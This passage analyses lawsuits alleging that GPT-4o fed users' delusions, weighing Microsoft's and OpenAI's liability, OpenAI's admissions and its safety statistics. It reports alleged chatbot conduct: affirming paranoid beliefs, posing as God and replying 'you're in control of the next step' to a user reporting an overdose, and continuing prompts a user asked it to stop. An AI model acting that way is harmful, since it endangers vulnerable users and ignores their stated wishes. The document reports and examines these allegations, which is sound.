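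Most plaintiffs in similar cases have not sued Microsoft. Filings in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) show that the seven suits of November 2025 each name three OpenAI companies and Sam Altman. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* states that Microsoft powers OpenAI's operations but does not name it as a defendant. Adam Raine's parents left room to add investors by naming ten "John Doe Investors" in their *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*. California plaintiffs can replace these placeholders with real names if they later learn who was responsible.

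Suing Microsoft gives a plaintiff a second company that could pay a judgment. It also makes Microsoft's internal records about GPT-4o easier to demand.

### Investment, hosting and rights to the models

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion, and Redmond reports that Microsoft's total investment has passed $13 billion. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and Microsoft had a right to part of the profits of OpenAI's for-profit arm rather than ordinary shares. OpenAI later valued that interest as equivalent to a 32.5% stake, excluding the effect of its recent funding rounds. A restructuring in October 2025 gave Microsoft a stake of about 27%. Microsoft is a minority owner and the nonprofit still governs OpenAI, although Redmond calls Microsoft OpenAI's "parent company".

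When OpenAI released GPT-4o, its exclusive cloud provider was Microsoft's Azure. By the time Lantieri sued, OpenAI could rent computers elsewhere, but it still had to offer its API only through Azure.

Microsoft also had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology when OpenAI released GPT-4o and when Lantieri sued. Under the October 2025 agreement, its rights to OpenAI's models and products last through 2032. On April 27, 2026, the companies made Microsoft's license non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). That change came after Lantieri sued and doesn't affect what Microsoft did in 2024.

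Microsoft offered GPT-4o to its business customers through Azure on the day OpenAI released it. Microsoft says in *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* that it reviewed every flagship model it added to that service, so it probably reviewed GPT-4o at some point. But Lantieri says she used ChatGPT, which is OpenAI's product, and reviewing a model for Azure customers is not the same as approving ChatGPT.

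### The joint review board

The Deployment Safety Board helps explain the accusation that Microsoft approved the release. Microsoft (2023) described it to the British government as a joint board with OpenAI and said the companies had established its processes in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or later used in products. Staff then prepared documents for the board on the model's risks and what they had done to reduce them. Microsoft wrote that several models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process. It also ran a separate safety review before using a model in its own products.

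Microsoft gave that account in October 2023, about seven months before GPT-4o came out. It is unconfirmed whether the board reviewed GPT-4o, whether Microsoft's members could have blocked a release, and who sat on the board at the time.

Testimony in 2026 suggests that the companies did not always follow the process. It was given at the trial of a suit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, said that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing, before the board had evaluated it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think the model posed a huge risk but wanted the companies to set a strong precedent. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had not been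 truthful about whether a new model needed the board's review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

Lantieri's lawyers could use the India episode to argue that Microsoft was careless about safety reviews. But if GPT-4o never went before the board, Microsoft could say in its defense that it never approved the model.

### First County Bank v. OpenAI

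First County Bank, the executor of Suzanne Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, Altman, Microsoft and 20 unnamed OpenAI employees and investors in San Francisco Superior Court on December 11, 2025. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, report that it was the first wrongful death suit over a chatbot to target Microsoft, and the first to connect a chatbot to a homicide.

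Adams, 83, lived in Greenwich, Connecticut, with her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker. Police say he beat and strangled her and then killed himself. They died on August 3, 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025). OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 four days later.

The bank alleges that Soelberg was already mentally unstable, and that over months of conversation ChatGPT confirmed his delusions and directed them at his mother. When a blinking printer in his mother's home office disturbed him, ChatGPT allegedly told him it was a surveillance device. When he said his mother and her friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents, it allegedly treated this as part of an assassination plot. The bank says ChatGPT listed more than ten attempts on his life, told him police officers and friends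 were working against him, and said it loved him. It allegedly never suggested that he speak to a mental health professional.

Some of these conversations are public because Soelberg posted hours of YouTube videos in which he scrolled through them. The public chats contain no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself. The bank says OpenAI has refused to give it the full history.

The bank alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a week so that it could launch a day before Google, and that Altman overrode objections from the safety team. It also alleges that OpenAI instructed ChatGPT not to challenge users' false premises. It accuses Microsoft of approving the release "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated." It is unconfirmed what evidence the bank has that Microsoft knew this.

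The bank's claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. It wants damages, including punitive damages, and an order requiring OpenAI to install safeguards in ChatGPT. OpenAI called the deaths "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it would review the filings, but did not address the merits. A Microsoft representative declined to comment immediately, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and searches found no later reply from the company.

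Soelberg's own estate brought the federal suit that Judge Seeborg allowed to continue in April 2026, as Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* records.

### Was Microsoft part of the chain of distribution?

Strict liability in California can apply to retailers, distributors and other businesses that help bring a defective product to consumers. In *Bolger v. Amazon.com* (2020), a state appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that exploded, even though another company had sold it through Amazon's website.

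A business can belong to this chain without ever owning or selling the product. *Bay Summit v. Shell Oil* (1996), a case about leaking plumbing, concerned Shell's liability as a company that had supplied plastic for the pipes. The plaintiff has to show that the business:

- benefited financially and directly from sales of the product
- played a necessary part in getting it to consumers
- controlled, or could substantially influence, how others made or distributed it

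Lantieri's best evidence is Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, which Ars Technica reports will stay at 20% under the amended deal. If that share covers subscriptions, Microsoft would receive $4 of a $20 monthly fee. Lantieri could also argue that GPT-4o depended on Azure, which was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when the model came out. The review board matters because she would have more trouble proving that Microsoft influenced the product itself.

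Microsoft could answer that it did not design ChatGPT, sell it to her or put its name on it. A power company also profits from a factory that depends on it, but it isn't liable for what the factory makes. No known evidence suggests that Azure was defective or that it made GPT-4o more likely to agree with users.

*Kasel v. Remington Arms* (1972) shows how a minority investor can become part of the chain of distribution. A hunter was injured when a shotgun shell made by a Mexican company exploded. Remington owned part of the company, gave it technical help and licensed its trademark to it. A California appeals court held that Remington could be strictly liable. Microsoft also invested in OpenAI and gave it technical support, but customers saw Remington's name on the shells, whereas ChatGPT carries OpenAI's. Microsoft also received a license to OpenAI's technology rather than granting one.

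In *Garcia*, the more recent Character.AI case, the mother also sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025). Judge Conway let product liability claims against Google continue on the theory that it had supplied a component of the app. The mother had alleged that Google contributed AI technology and helped build it into the product. To use that reasoning, Lantieri would need evidence that Microsoft not only provided computers but also helped shape GPT-4o or ChatGPT.

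A strict liability claim could make Microsoft pay much more than a negligence claim would. Suppose a jury awarded Lantieri $1 million for pain and suffering and found Microsoft 10% responsible. In a negligence case, Microsoft would owe $100,000. Under *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), a company in the chain of distribution can owe the whole $1 million in a strict liability case. But if the judge decides that ChatGPT is a service, strict liability won't apply to either company.

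### Was Microsoft careless about the release?

A negligence claim would focus on Microsoft's own conduct, as the Adams estate's accusation does. Owning part of OpenAI would not by itself give Microsoft a duty of care toward Lantieri.

Her lawyers could argue that Microsoft took on the duty by agreeing to review models. Under California's rule on negligent undertakings, a company that agrees to do safety work for another business can be liable to outsiders whom the work should protect. The plaintiff must show that the company did the work carelessly, and also that its carelessness increased the danger, that it had taken over a duty the other business owed to her, or that she was hurt because someone relied on its work.

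The most relevant precedent favors Microsoft. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which owned half of the implant maker, Dow Corning, and had researched the safety of silicone for it. The California Supreme Court held that Dow Chemical owed the women no duty because its research was too far removed from the implants in time and purpose.

Lantieri could distinguish that case if Microsoft reviewed GPT-4o itself shortly before the launch and knew that ChatGPT would offer it to the public. Meeting minutes showing that Microsoft's representatives learned of the shortened tests and still approved the model would help her greatly, and much more than a general agreement between the companies to cooperate on safety.

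Even with such minutes, Microsoft could argue that its approval made no difference. If OpenAI could and would have released GPT-4o over Microsoft's objection, the approval probably didn't cause Lantieri's injuries. She would need evidence that Microsoft could have stopped the release, delayed it or persuaded OpenAI to make the model safer.

Another difficulty is that Microsoft's alleged approval covered only the version of GPT-4o released in May 2024, which OpenAI later updated. Lantieri would have to show either that the flaw that harmed her was already in that version or that Microsoft also had a part in the update that introduced it.

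Lantieri's claim is simpler than the Adams estate's in one respect, because she says ChatGPT harmed her as its user. Adams never used ChatGPT, so her estate has to connect Microsoft's alleged approval to a violent act by her son.

### Did the two companies run a joint business?

Under California law, each member of a joint venture can be liable for wrongs another member commits in the course of the business. If Microsoft and OpenAI ran ChatGPT as a joint venture, Lantieri could hold Microsoft responsible for OpenAI's conduct without proving that Microsoft was careless. She would have to show that the two companies combined their resources for a single business, that each owned part of it, that they controlled it together, and that they agreed to share its profits and losses.

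The companies combined resources and call their relationship a partnership, but businesses use that word for many kinds of contract. OpenAI pays Microsoft out of its revenue, and under California partnership law, sharing gross returns doesn't by itself make two businesses partners. Microsoft could lose its investment if OpenAI failed, as any shareholder could.

The main dispute would probably be over joint control. In the Musk case, Musk's lawyers argued that Microsoft's rights to approve certain decisions gave it effective control over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business, GeekWire reports. Even if that were true, approval rights over a corporate restructuring would not show that Microsoft controlled how OpenAI trained or tested ChatGPT.

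Both sides could cite the firing of Altman by OpenAI's nonprofit board in November 2023. Microsoft had no vote on the decision, which suggests it did not control OpenAI. But Altman returned within days, after Microsoft offered jobs to him and OpenAI's staff, which suggests it had considerable influence. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, spent much of his two and a half hours of testimony on that episode, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

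### Rulings on Microsoft's role

Searches found no ruling on whether Microsoft can be liable for harm from GPT-4o, and no order dismissing the company from Lantieri's suit or the Adams estate's. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy moved the Adams case into the coordinated proceeding over the bank's objection. He also paused further challenges to the complaints in the coordinated cases until a trial judge was assigned, which would have delayed any demurrer by Microsoft.

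In January 2026, the judge in the Musk case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, threw out two of Musk's claims against Microsoft, for unjust enrichment and interference with a contract. She let his claim that Microsoft had aided and abetted a breach of duty by OpenAI go to trial, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). That alleged breach concerned OpenAI's charitable mission, so the ruling doesn't establish that Microsoft owed ChatGPT's users a duty of care.

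## What did OpenAI know about users in crisis, and what has it changed?

In May 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that a flattering chatbot could raise mental health concerns. Three months later, it acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion. Since then it has retrained ChatGPT's default model, begun sending sensitive conversations to other models, and withdrawn GPT-4o. Most of the evidence that these changes help comes from OpenAI, although outside researchers have also found that its newer models affirm delusions less often.

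### Knowledge, later fixes and Lantieri's dates

What OpenAI knew, and when, affects whether it should have warned Lantieri. Punitive damages could also depend on what it knew, because her lawyers would probably have to prove that the company consciously disregarded people's safety.

Changes OpenAI made later could help her show that a safer chatbot was feasible, at least on a strict liability claim. California limits such evidence in negligence cases only when the company acted after the injury, so jurors could hear about earlier improvements under either claim. They would still have to decide whether OpenAI could have made those improvements in time to protect her.

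The dates of Lantieri's GPT-4o use are unconfirmed, but her five weeks with it almost certainly ended by February 13, 2026, when OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT for most users. The later those weeks were, the more OpenAI had already admitted publicly.

### Safety testing before the launch

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party for GPT-4o before safety testing began. One person told the newspaper anonymously, "We basically failed at the process." The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* reported that the company compressed the tests into one week. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, said the schedule had been "squeezed" and that staff were "rethinking our whole way of doing it."

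OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held conceded that the launch had been stressful, as Windows Central reported, but denied that the company had cut corners on safety.

The staff accounts support the allegation by Suzanne Adams's estate that OpenAI rushed the tests, but they don't show that slower testing would have protected Lantieri. The preparedness team looks for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An extra month of that work might have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o would answer a frightened user who thought her neighbors were spying. OpenAI has said that even a year later, none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Lantieri's lawyers would need evidence that the short schedule kept OpenAI from running a relevant test, or that someone at the company had raised the problem.

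OpenAI published the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), its safety report on the model, almost three months after the launch. In it, the company wrote that it thoroughly evaluates new models and builds in safeguards before deploying them. It also reported that some early testers had written to GPT-4o as though they were forming a bond with it, and called for more study of the effects over longer periods. OpenAI had therefore identified emotional attachment as a possible problem by August 2024, but this does not show that it foresaw psychosis.

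Michael Lines's lawyers allege that OpenAI's internal research had flagged risks of loneliness and isolation (So, 2026, *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death*). In March 2025, OpenAI researchers and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week study of ChatGPT users, which Florida's attorney general cites in the state's *Complaint* against OpenAI. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialized less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But they chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use.

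Other plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of ignoring explicit warnings. Fortune reported that the seven suits of November 2025 include an allegation that people inside the company had warned that GPT-4o was sycophantic and "psychologically manipulative." The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. No court has found either accusation proved. If such warnings exist, their dates and wording would matter, because a memo about flattery would help Lantieri much less than one about delusions.

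### OpenAI's admissions in August 2025

OpenAI's explanation of the April 2025 update concerned a version of GPT-4o that it had already withdrawn. On August 4, 2025, it made a broader admission, writing that there had been rare instances in which GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency."

OpenAI went further in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on August 26, the day Adam Raine's parents sued. The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide but give an unsafe answer many messages later. OpenAI also wrote that the classifiers it uses to decide which content to block sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

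OpenAI gave an example close to the allegations in the delusion cases, in which a user who has not slept for two nights says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might not recognize this belief as dangerous and, by responding with curiosity, "could subtly reinforce it." The company said it was working on updating GPT-5 to explain the danger of sleep deprivation and recommend rest.

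These statements would help Lantieri most if she used GPT-4o after August 2025. They could still help if she used it earlier, because OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" about the weakness in long conversations. Her lawyers could demand the internal records that show when the company learned this.

The headline of a Psychiatric Times article that month, *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025), overstated what the company had admitted. OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards sometimes failed and that ChatGPT could reinforce a dangerous belief, but not that ChatGPT made anyone ill.

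### Alleged warnings about particular users

Some plaintiffs allege that OpenAI received warnings about individual users. A woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in April 2026, alleging that her former boyfriend, a GPT-4o user, stalked and threatened her. She alleges that in August 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account. A member of the safety team allegedly restored it the next day and called the deactivation a mistake, although one of the man's chats was titled "Violence list expansion."

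Nathan Mubasher, a lawyer quoted in Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026), thinks that decision is harder to defend than the chatbot's replies, because a person made it. OpenAI said it was reviewing the suit and had suspended the relevant accounts.

Paul Hebert, who sued in May 2026, alleges that OpenAI failed to respond to four notifications about suicide in 2025, according to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged Lantieri's conversations, or whether she or a relative contacted the company. A record of either would be stronger evidence than a general statement about users in distress.

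### Break reminders and routing

In August 2025 OpenAI began showing reminders to take a break during very long sessions. A reminder might persuade a tired person to go to bed, which matters because lost sleep can contribute to psychosis. But the user can dismiss it, and someone who believes she is on an urgent mission has a reason to do so. Digital Watch's *Rare but real, mental health risks at ChatGPT scale* reports a similar criticism, that warnings may not reach people in crisis.

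None of the measures in OpenAI's August and October 2025 announcements, including the break reminder, tells users that long conversations can reinforce a delusion. Rita Chesterton asks in her suit for a prominent warning about ChatGPT's tendency to support unfounded ideas, the New Jersey Globe reports. OpenAI could say that it disclosed the problem on its website, but Lantieri could reply that few people read a company's blog before opening its app.

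OpenAI announced another change on September 2, 2025, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. Even if a user had selected a different model, ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. That could have protected a subscriber who chose GPT-4o that autumn. Some subscribers objected when ChatGPT began switching models mid-chat.

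Routing a conversation to a second model works only if ChatGPT recognizes the danger. It could easily miss an indirect request, such as the request for tall buildings open to the public in psychosis-bench. Since extra reasoning made little difference in *DelusionEval*, any benefit from routing may depend more on how OpenAI trained the second model.

### How many users show signs of psychosis or mania?

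On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it put the share of weekly users with possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania at about 0.07%. With about 800 million weekly users, that comes to:

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week

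City AM's *ChatGPT* reported the same total. Jason Nagata, a UCSF professor who studies young adults' use of technology, said that even such a small percentage "can be quite a few people," according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms*.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people appear in more than one group, so adding the three figures would overstate the total.

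OpenAI made the estimates by writing detailed guides to the signs of each kind of distress, having outside clinicians review its definitions, and measuring how often the signs appeared in ChatGPT conversations. The 560,000 figure is based on those signs, and nobody examined the people it counts. OpenAI called the result an initial analysis that might "change materially" as its methods improved.

These signs are hard to count mainly because they are so rare. Suppose the detection system wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 users who show no signs of psychosis or mania. Among 800 million people, that would be about 400,000 mistakes, so only 160,000 of the 560,000 flags would be correct. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases. The system also misses people, including anyone who hides the symptoms or writes about them in an ordinary way, so the true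 number could be higher or lower than the number flagged.

The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT causes psychosis. The World Health Organization estimates that about 0.3% of people have schizophrenia, which would be 2.4 million people in a population of 800 million. Many of the users OpenAI counted could have been ill before they used ChatGPT. For Lantieri, the figure is more useful as evidence that OpenAI could foresee vulnerable users, and after October 2025 the company could hardly deny expecting people with psychosis to talk to its chatbot.

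### What improved by 65% to 80%?

OpenAI published those estimates to accompany a GPT-5 update that had gone live on October 3. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had helped by writing ideal answers, analyzing or rating replies, or advising on the approach. The company said the update led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards.

That headline figure compares the new GPT-5 with the version of GPT-5 from August 15. It isn't a comparison with GPT-4o, the model in Lantieri's suit. OpenAI reported three sets of results:

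| What OpenAI measured | Who judged | Compared with | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undesired replies in real conversations | OpenAI's own estimate | August GPT-5 | down 65% | down 65% | down about 80% |
| Acceptable replies in difficult test conversations | Automated graders | August GPT-5 | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
| Undesired replies in difficult conversations | Clinicians | GPT-4o | down 39% | down 52% | down 42% |

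The clinicians' ratings are the most relevant to Lantieri because they include GPT-4o and don't depend on another AI model's judgment. The new GPT-5 gave about 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in the psychosis and mania category. OpenAI did not say what share of GPT-4o's replies the clinicians rated undesired, so the result doesn't show how often either model failed.

The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Coin tosses would agree about half the time, so the clinicians' agreement was better than chance but modest. OpenAI could use it to argue that even experts have no settled standard for answering a person with delusions. Lantieri's lawyers could answer that the clinicians still saw a clear difference between the models.

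The jump from 27% to 92% should be read with more caution. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Because a model's replies vary, an unchanged model would probably do somewhat better if retested on cases it had failed. That is unlikely to explain such a large gain, but it could make the gain look larger than it is. OpenAI also used its guides to both train and grade the new model, and a clinician with a different view of good care might grade the replies differently.

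OpenAI's figures depend heavily on how they were measured. In August, OpenAI said GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. If the October update then removed 65% of the remaining poor replies, the total reduction from GPT-4o would be at least 1 − (0.75 × 0.35), or about 74%. The clinicians found a 39% reduction. These measurements cover different conversations, so they don't have to match, but the gap is a good reason not to treat the 65% figure as a comparison with GPT-4o.

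The update seems to have made the model only slightly worse in other respects. On a test of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. Under the risk-benefit test, Lantieri's lawyers could cite those small losses as evidence that a safer design doesn't have to make a chatbot much less useful. OpenAI could object that a test of factual questions doesn't measure other qualities its users value, such as warmth.

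OpenAI also said that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations, in a test involving requests for suicide or self-harm instructions. Refusing those requests doesn't show that a model will still question a delusion it has been discussing for weeks.

In one of OpenAI's examples of the behavior it wanted, a user writes that aircraft are targeting him and stealing his thoughts. The model acknowledges his fear, tells him that no aircraft can do this, and suggests a doctor, a friend or a crisis line. It then invites him to keep talking. The invitation might keep a frightened person calm until help arrives, but it also prolongs the conversation, which is one of the behaviors that plaintiffs blame for feeding delusions.

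The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* contrasted the improvements with OpenAI's commercial interest in keeping people engaged, citing a leaked strategy paper from January 2025. OpenAI says it doesn't measure success by the time people spend in ChatGPT.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Fortune (2025) reported that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users complained that the new model lacked warmth, and some grieved the loss of what they saw as a relationship. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for subscribers and was still offering it that autumn, when independent clinicians found that the new GPT-5 gave far fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o. If Lantieri used GPT-4o then, her lawyers could ask why OpenAI kept selling access to a model it had reason to think was less safe.

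OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026, that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so two weeks later despite users' protests and petitions. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that it had improved the personality of its newer models. OpenAI did not present the withdrawal as a safety measure, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that the company considered GPT-4o dangerous.

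OpenAI can cite the protests as proof that people valued GPT-4o's manner. Lantieri's lawyers can use the protesters' grief to argue that users had developed the emotional dependence OpenAI had written about in 2024.

### Newer safeguards and outside tests

In 2026 OpenAI described safety summaries, which give ChatGPT short notes about signs of risk from earlier conversations. They address a weakness the company had acknowledged in August 2025, when it said it was still researching how to make safeguards carry over between chats. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm, but those results don't cover delusions.

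The notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note could affect later conversations. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes, which suggests the feature does little harm to everyday use.

Daily Journal reports that OpenAI has also introduced parental controls, a system that predicts whether a user is under 18, and an expert council on well-being. The parental controls and age prediction would not have protected Lantieri if she was an adult.

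Few outside tests compare ChatGPT before and after the October 2025 update. The closest is by Kirgis and colleagues, whose API tests showed GPT-5 improving sharply between August and October 2025. The timing fits OpenAI's account of an improvement, though they found that the problem was already smaller in the ChatGPT app than in the API.

Florida's *Complaint*, filed in June 2026, cites much less favorable tests. In one, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers and obtained plans for drug use and self-injury from ChatGPT. In another, the psychiatrist Andrew Clark found that 90% of the time, chatbots endorsed a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month. Both studies came out in August 2025, so they can't show whether the October update worked.

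*DelusionEval* found that GPT-5.4 still produced delusional content in some replies, but much less often than GPT-4o, which suggests that OpenAI has since reduced the problem.

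## How does the case compare with similar suits, and where do they stand?

Lantieri is one of several people who survived a mental health crisis and sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fed their delusions. Her suit is most similar to Rita Chesterton's, which targets the same companies, and to that of Michael Lines, who also nearly died. Searches found no trial or verdict in any of these cases. San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman is handling many of the California suits together, but it is unconfirmed whether Lantieri's is among them.

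### The other survivors

Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old from Wisconsin, had no earlier diagnosis of mental illness, according to *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (Steakin, 2025). He came to believe he had found a theory of faster-than-light travel. He spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities, according to *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc., Amended Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025).

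Allan Brooks, 48, also had no history of mental illness, according to his suit. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that over 21 days and about 300 hours of conversation, Brooks had become convinced he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Fortune reports that he alleges financial, reputational and emotional harm. Tech Justice Law Project's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., Amended Complaint* (2025) names three OpenAI companies and Sam Altman as defendants, as Irwin's complaint does.

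A petition accompanying the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) attributes delusional disorder and suicidal thoughts in Hannah Madden, 32, to her use of ChatGPT, but doesn't describe the delusion. The order also lists suits by plaintiffs named Jacquez, in Alameda County, and DeCruise, in San Diego County. It gives only their courts and case numbers, so the comparison below leaves out both suits.

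| Plaintiff | Length of use | Earlier diagnosis | Alleged delusion | Alleged injury | Defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lantieri | Five weeks | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Psychotic episode and near-fatal injuries | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Irwin | Unconfirmed | None | A theory of faster-than-light travel | 63 days in psychiatric facilities | OpenAI, Altman |
| Brooks | 21 days of heavy use | None | A new kind of mathematics | Financial, reputational and emotional harm | OpenAI, Altman |
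| Madden | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Delusional disorder and suicidal thoughts | OpenAI, Altman |
| Chesterton | Since 2023, with nine days of very heavy use | Unconfirmed | Discovering the "meaning of life" | Psychotic break and lasting impairments | OpenAI, Altman, Microsoft |
| Lines | Weeks, during a manic episode | Bipolar disorder | Being Jesus Christ | Near-fatal overdose | OpenAI, but not Microsoft |

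Some of the resemblance between these suits comes from their lawyers. The same two legal groups represent Irwin, Brooks and Madden. One of them, the Social Media Victims Law Center, attributes the harm in all seven November 2025 suits to the same features: persistent memory, human-like empathy cues and sycophantic replies. The petition applies the phrase "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight people it covers, including Adam Raine, and lists a wrongful death claim for Madden, who is alive. The repeated phrase therefore does not amount to eight separate medical findings. Chat logs and hospital records would be much better evidence of how alike the cases are.

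### Rita Chesterton

Chesterton, an official at Lafayette College in Pennsylvania, had used ChatGPT since 2023 for tasks such as building a database and drafting advertisements. In the summer of 2025, after her therapist suggested that she might be autistic, she began asking it about autism and psychology, Redmond reports. The complaint says she was soon asking it day and night to analyze her childhood memories, her relationships and her performance at work. When she told it she was discovering the meaning of life, it allegedly agreed.

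The New Jersey Globe reports that she exchanged 1,600 chats with ChatGPT in nine days, or about 178 messages a day if each "chat" was a single message. Days later, as she left for a family vacation in Mexico, she began to have delusions and behave obsessively, and she threatened to hurt and kill people close to her. She went through a partial hospitalization program and tried to return to work, but went on medical leave after a setback in January 2026.

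Chesterton's two years of earlier ChatGPT use could help either side. Her lawyers can say that she used it safely until OpenAI made it more dangerous. They point to a memory feature introduced in April 2025, which let GPT-4o tailor its replies to a detailed profile of the user, and allege that OpenAI had removed an instruction to reject false premises. OpenAI can answer that her life had changed too, since she had just begun to wonder whether she was autistic.

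The two press accounts disagree about when she asked ChatGPT about autism. The New Jersey Globe says 2023, and Redmond says 2025. If the Globe is right, she discussed the subject with ChatGPT for about two years before becoming ill, which would make the topic itself a less likely trigger. Redmond's date fits better with the rapid decline the complaint describes.

Chesterton also alleges that she repeatedly asked ChatGPT to stop ending its replies with questions and suggestions, and that it kept starting again. If the log confirms this, it would be useful evidence of a design defect, because she would have tried and failed to turn off a feature that prolonged the conversation. It would also make it harder for OpenAI to blame her for continuing the conversation, though it wouldn't show that the questions made her ill.

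Her continuing symptoms raise a similar difficulty. She says she still has frequent mental health episodes, neurological impairments and heightened sensitivity to her surroundings, which her lawyers would present as lasting damage from the crisis. OpenAI could argue that a setback six months later points to an underlying illness, as a second episode did in Ms. A's case.

### Michael Lines

Lines sued in San Francisco on July 1, 2026. Unlike Irwin and Brooks, he had a known serious mental illness. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that he has bipolar disorder and that he alleges ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

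The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* says that Lines spent weeks in a worsening manic episode, telling GPT-4o that he was Jesus Christ and wanted to "come home" to God. According to the complaint, he begged for help, and GPT-4o posed as God and promised, "I'll meet you there." Minutes before he lost consciousness from an overdose, he allegedly told it that he had taken enough pills to kill himself. It replied, "you're in control of the next step," and said it was there to support him. Paramedics found him hours later, barely alive.

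The last exchange is powerful evidence if the quotations are accurate and complete. A crisis counselor might also tell someone they are in control, but a person who has just reported an overdose needs an ambulance. The quoted lines don't show whether GPT-4o also urged him to call one. If it did so several times, jurors might see the conversation differently, although they could still blame OpenAI for the weeks before it.

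The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems stored everything Lines wrote and built a psychiatric profile of him. His lawyers could use stored notes about mania to argue that ChatGPT had enough information to respond more carefully. The notes alone wouldn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about him, because software can save and reuse such details without an employee reading them.

### What the differences mean for proof

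Lines's diagnosis gives OpenAI an obvious alternative explanation for his mania. But even if jurors decide that the mania would have happened anyway, they could find that GPT-4o's replies on the final day contributed to his overdose. He would then recover damages for the overdose without proving that the chatbot caused his illness.

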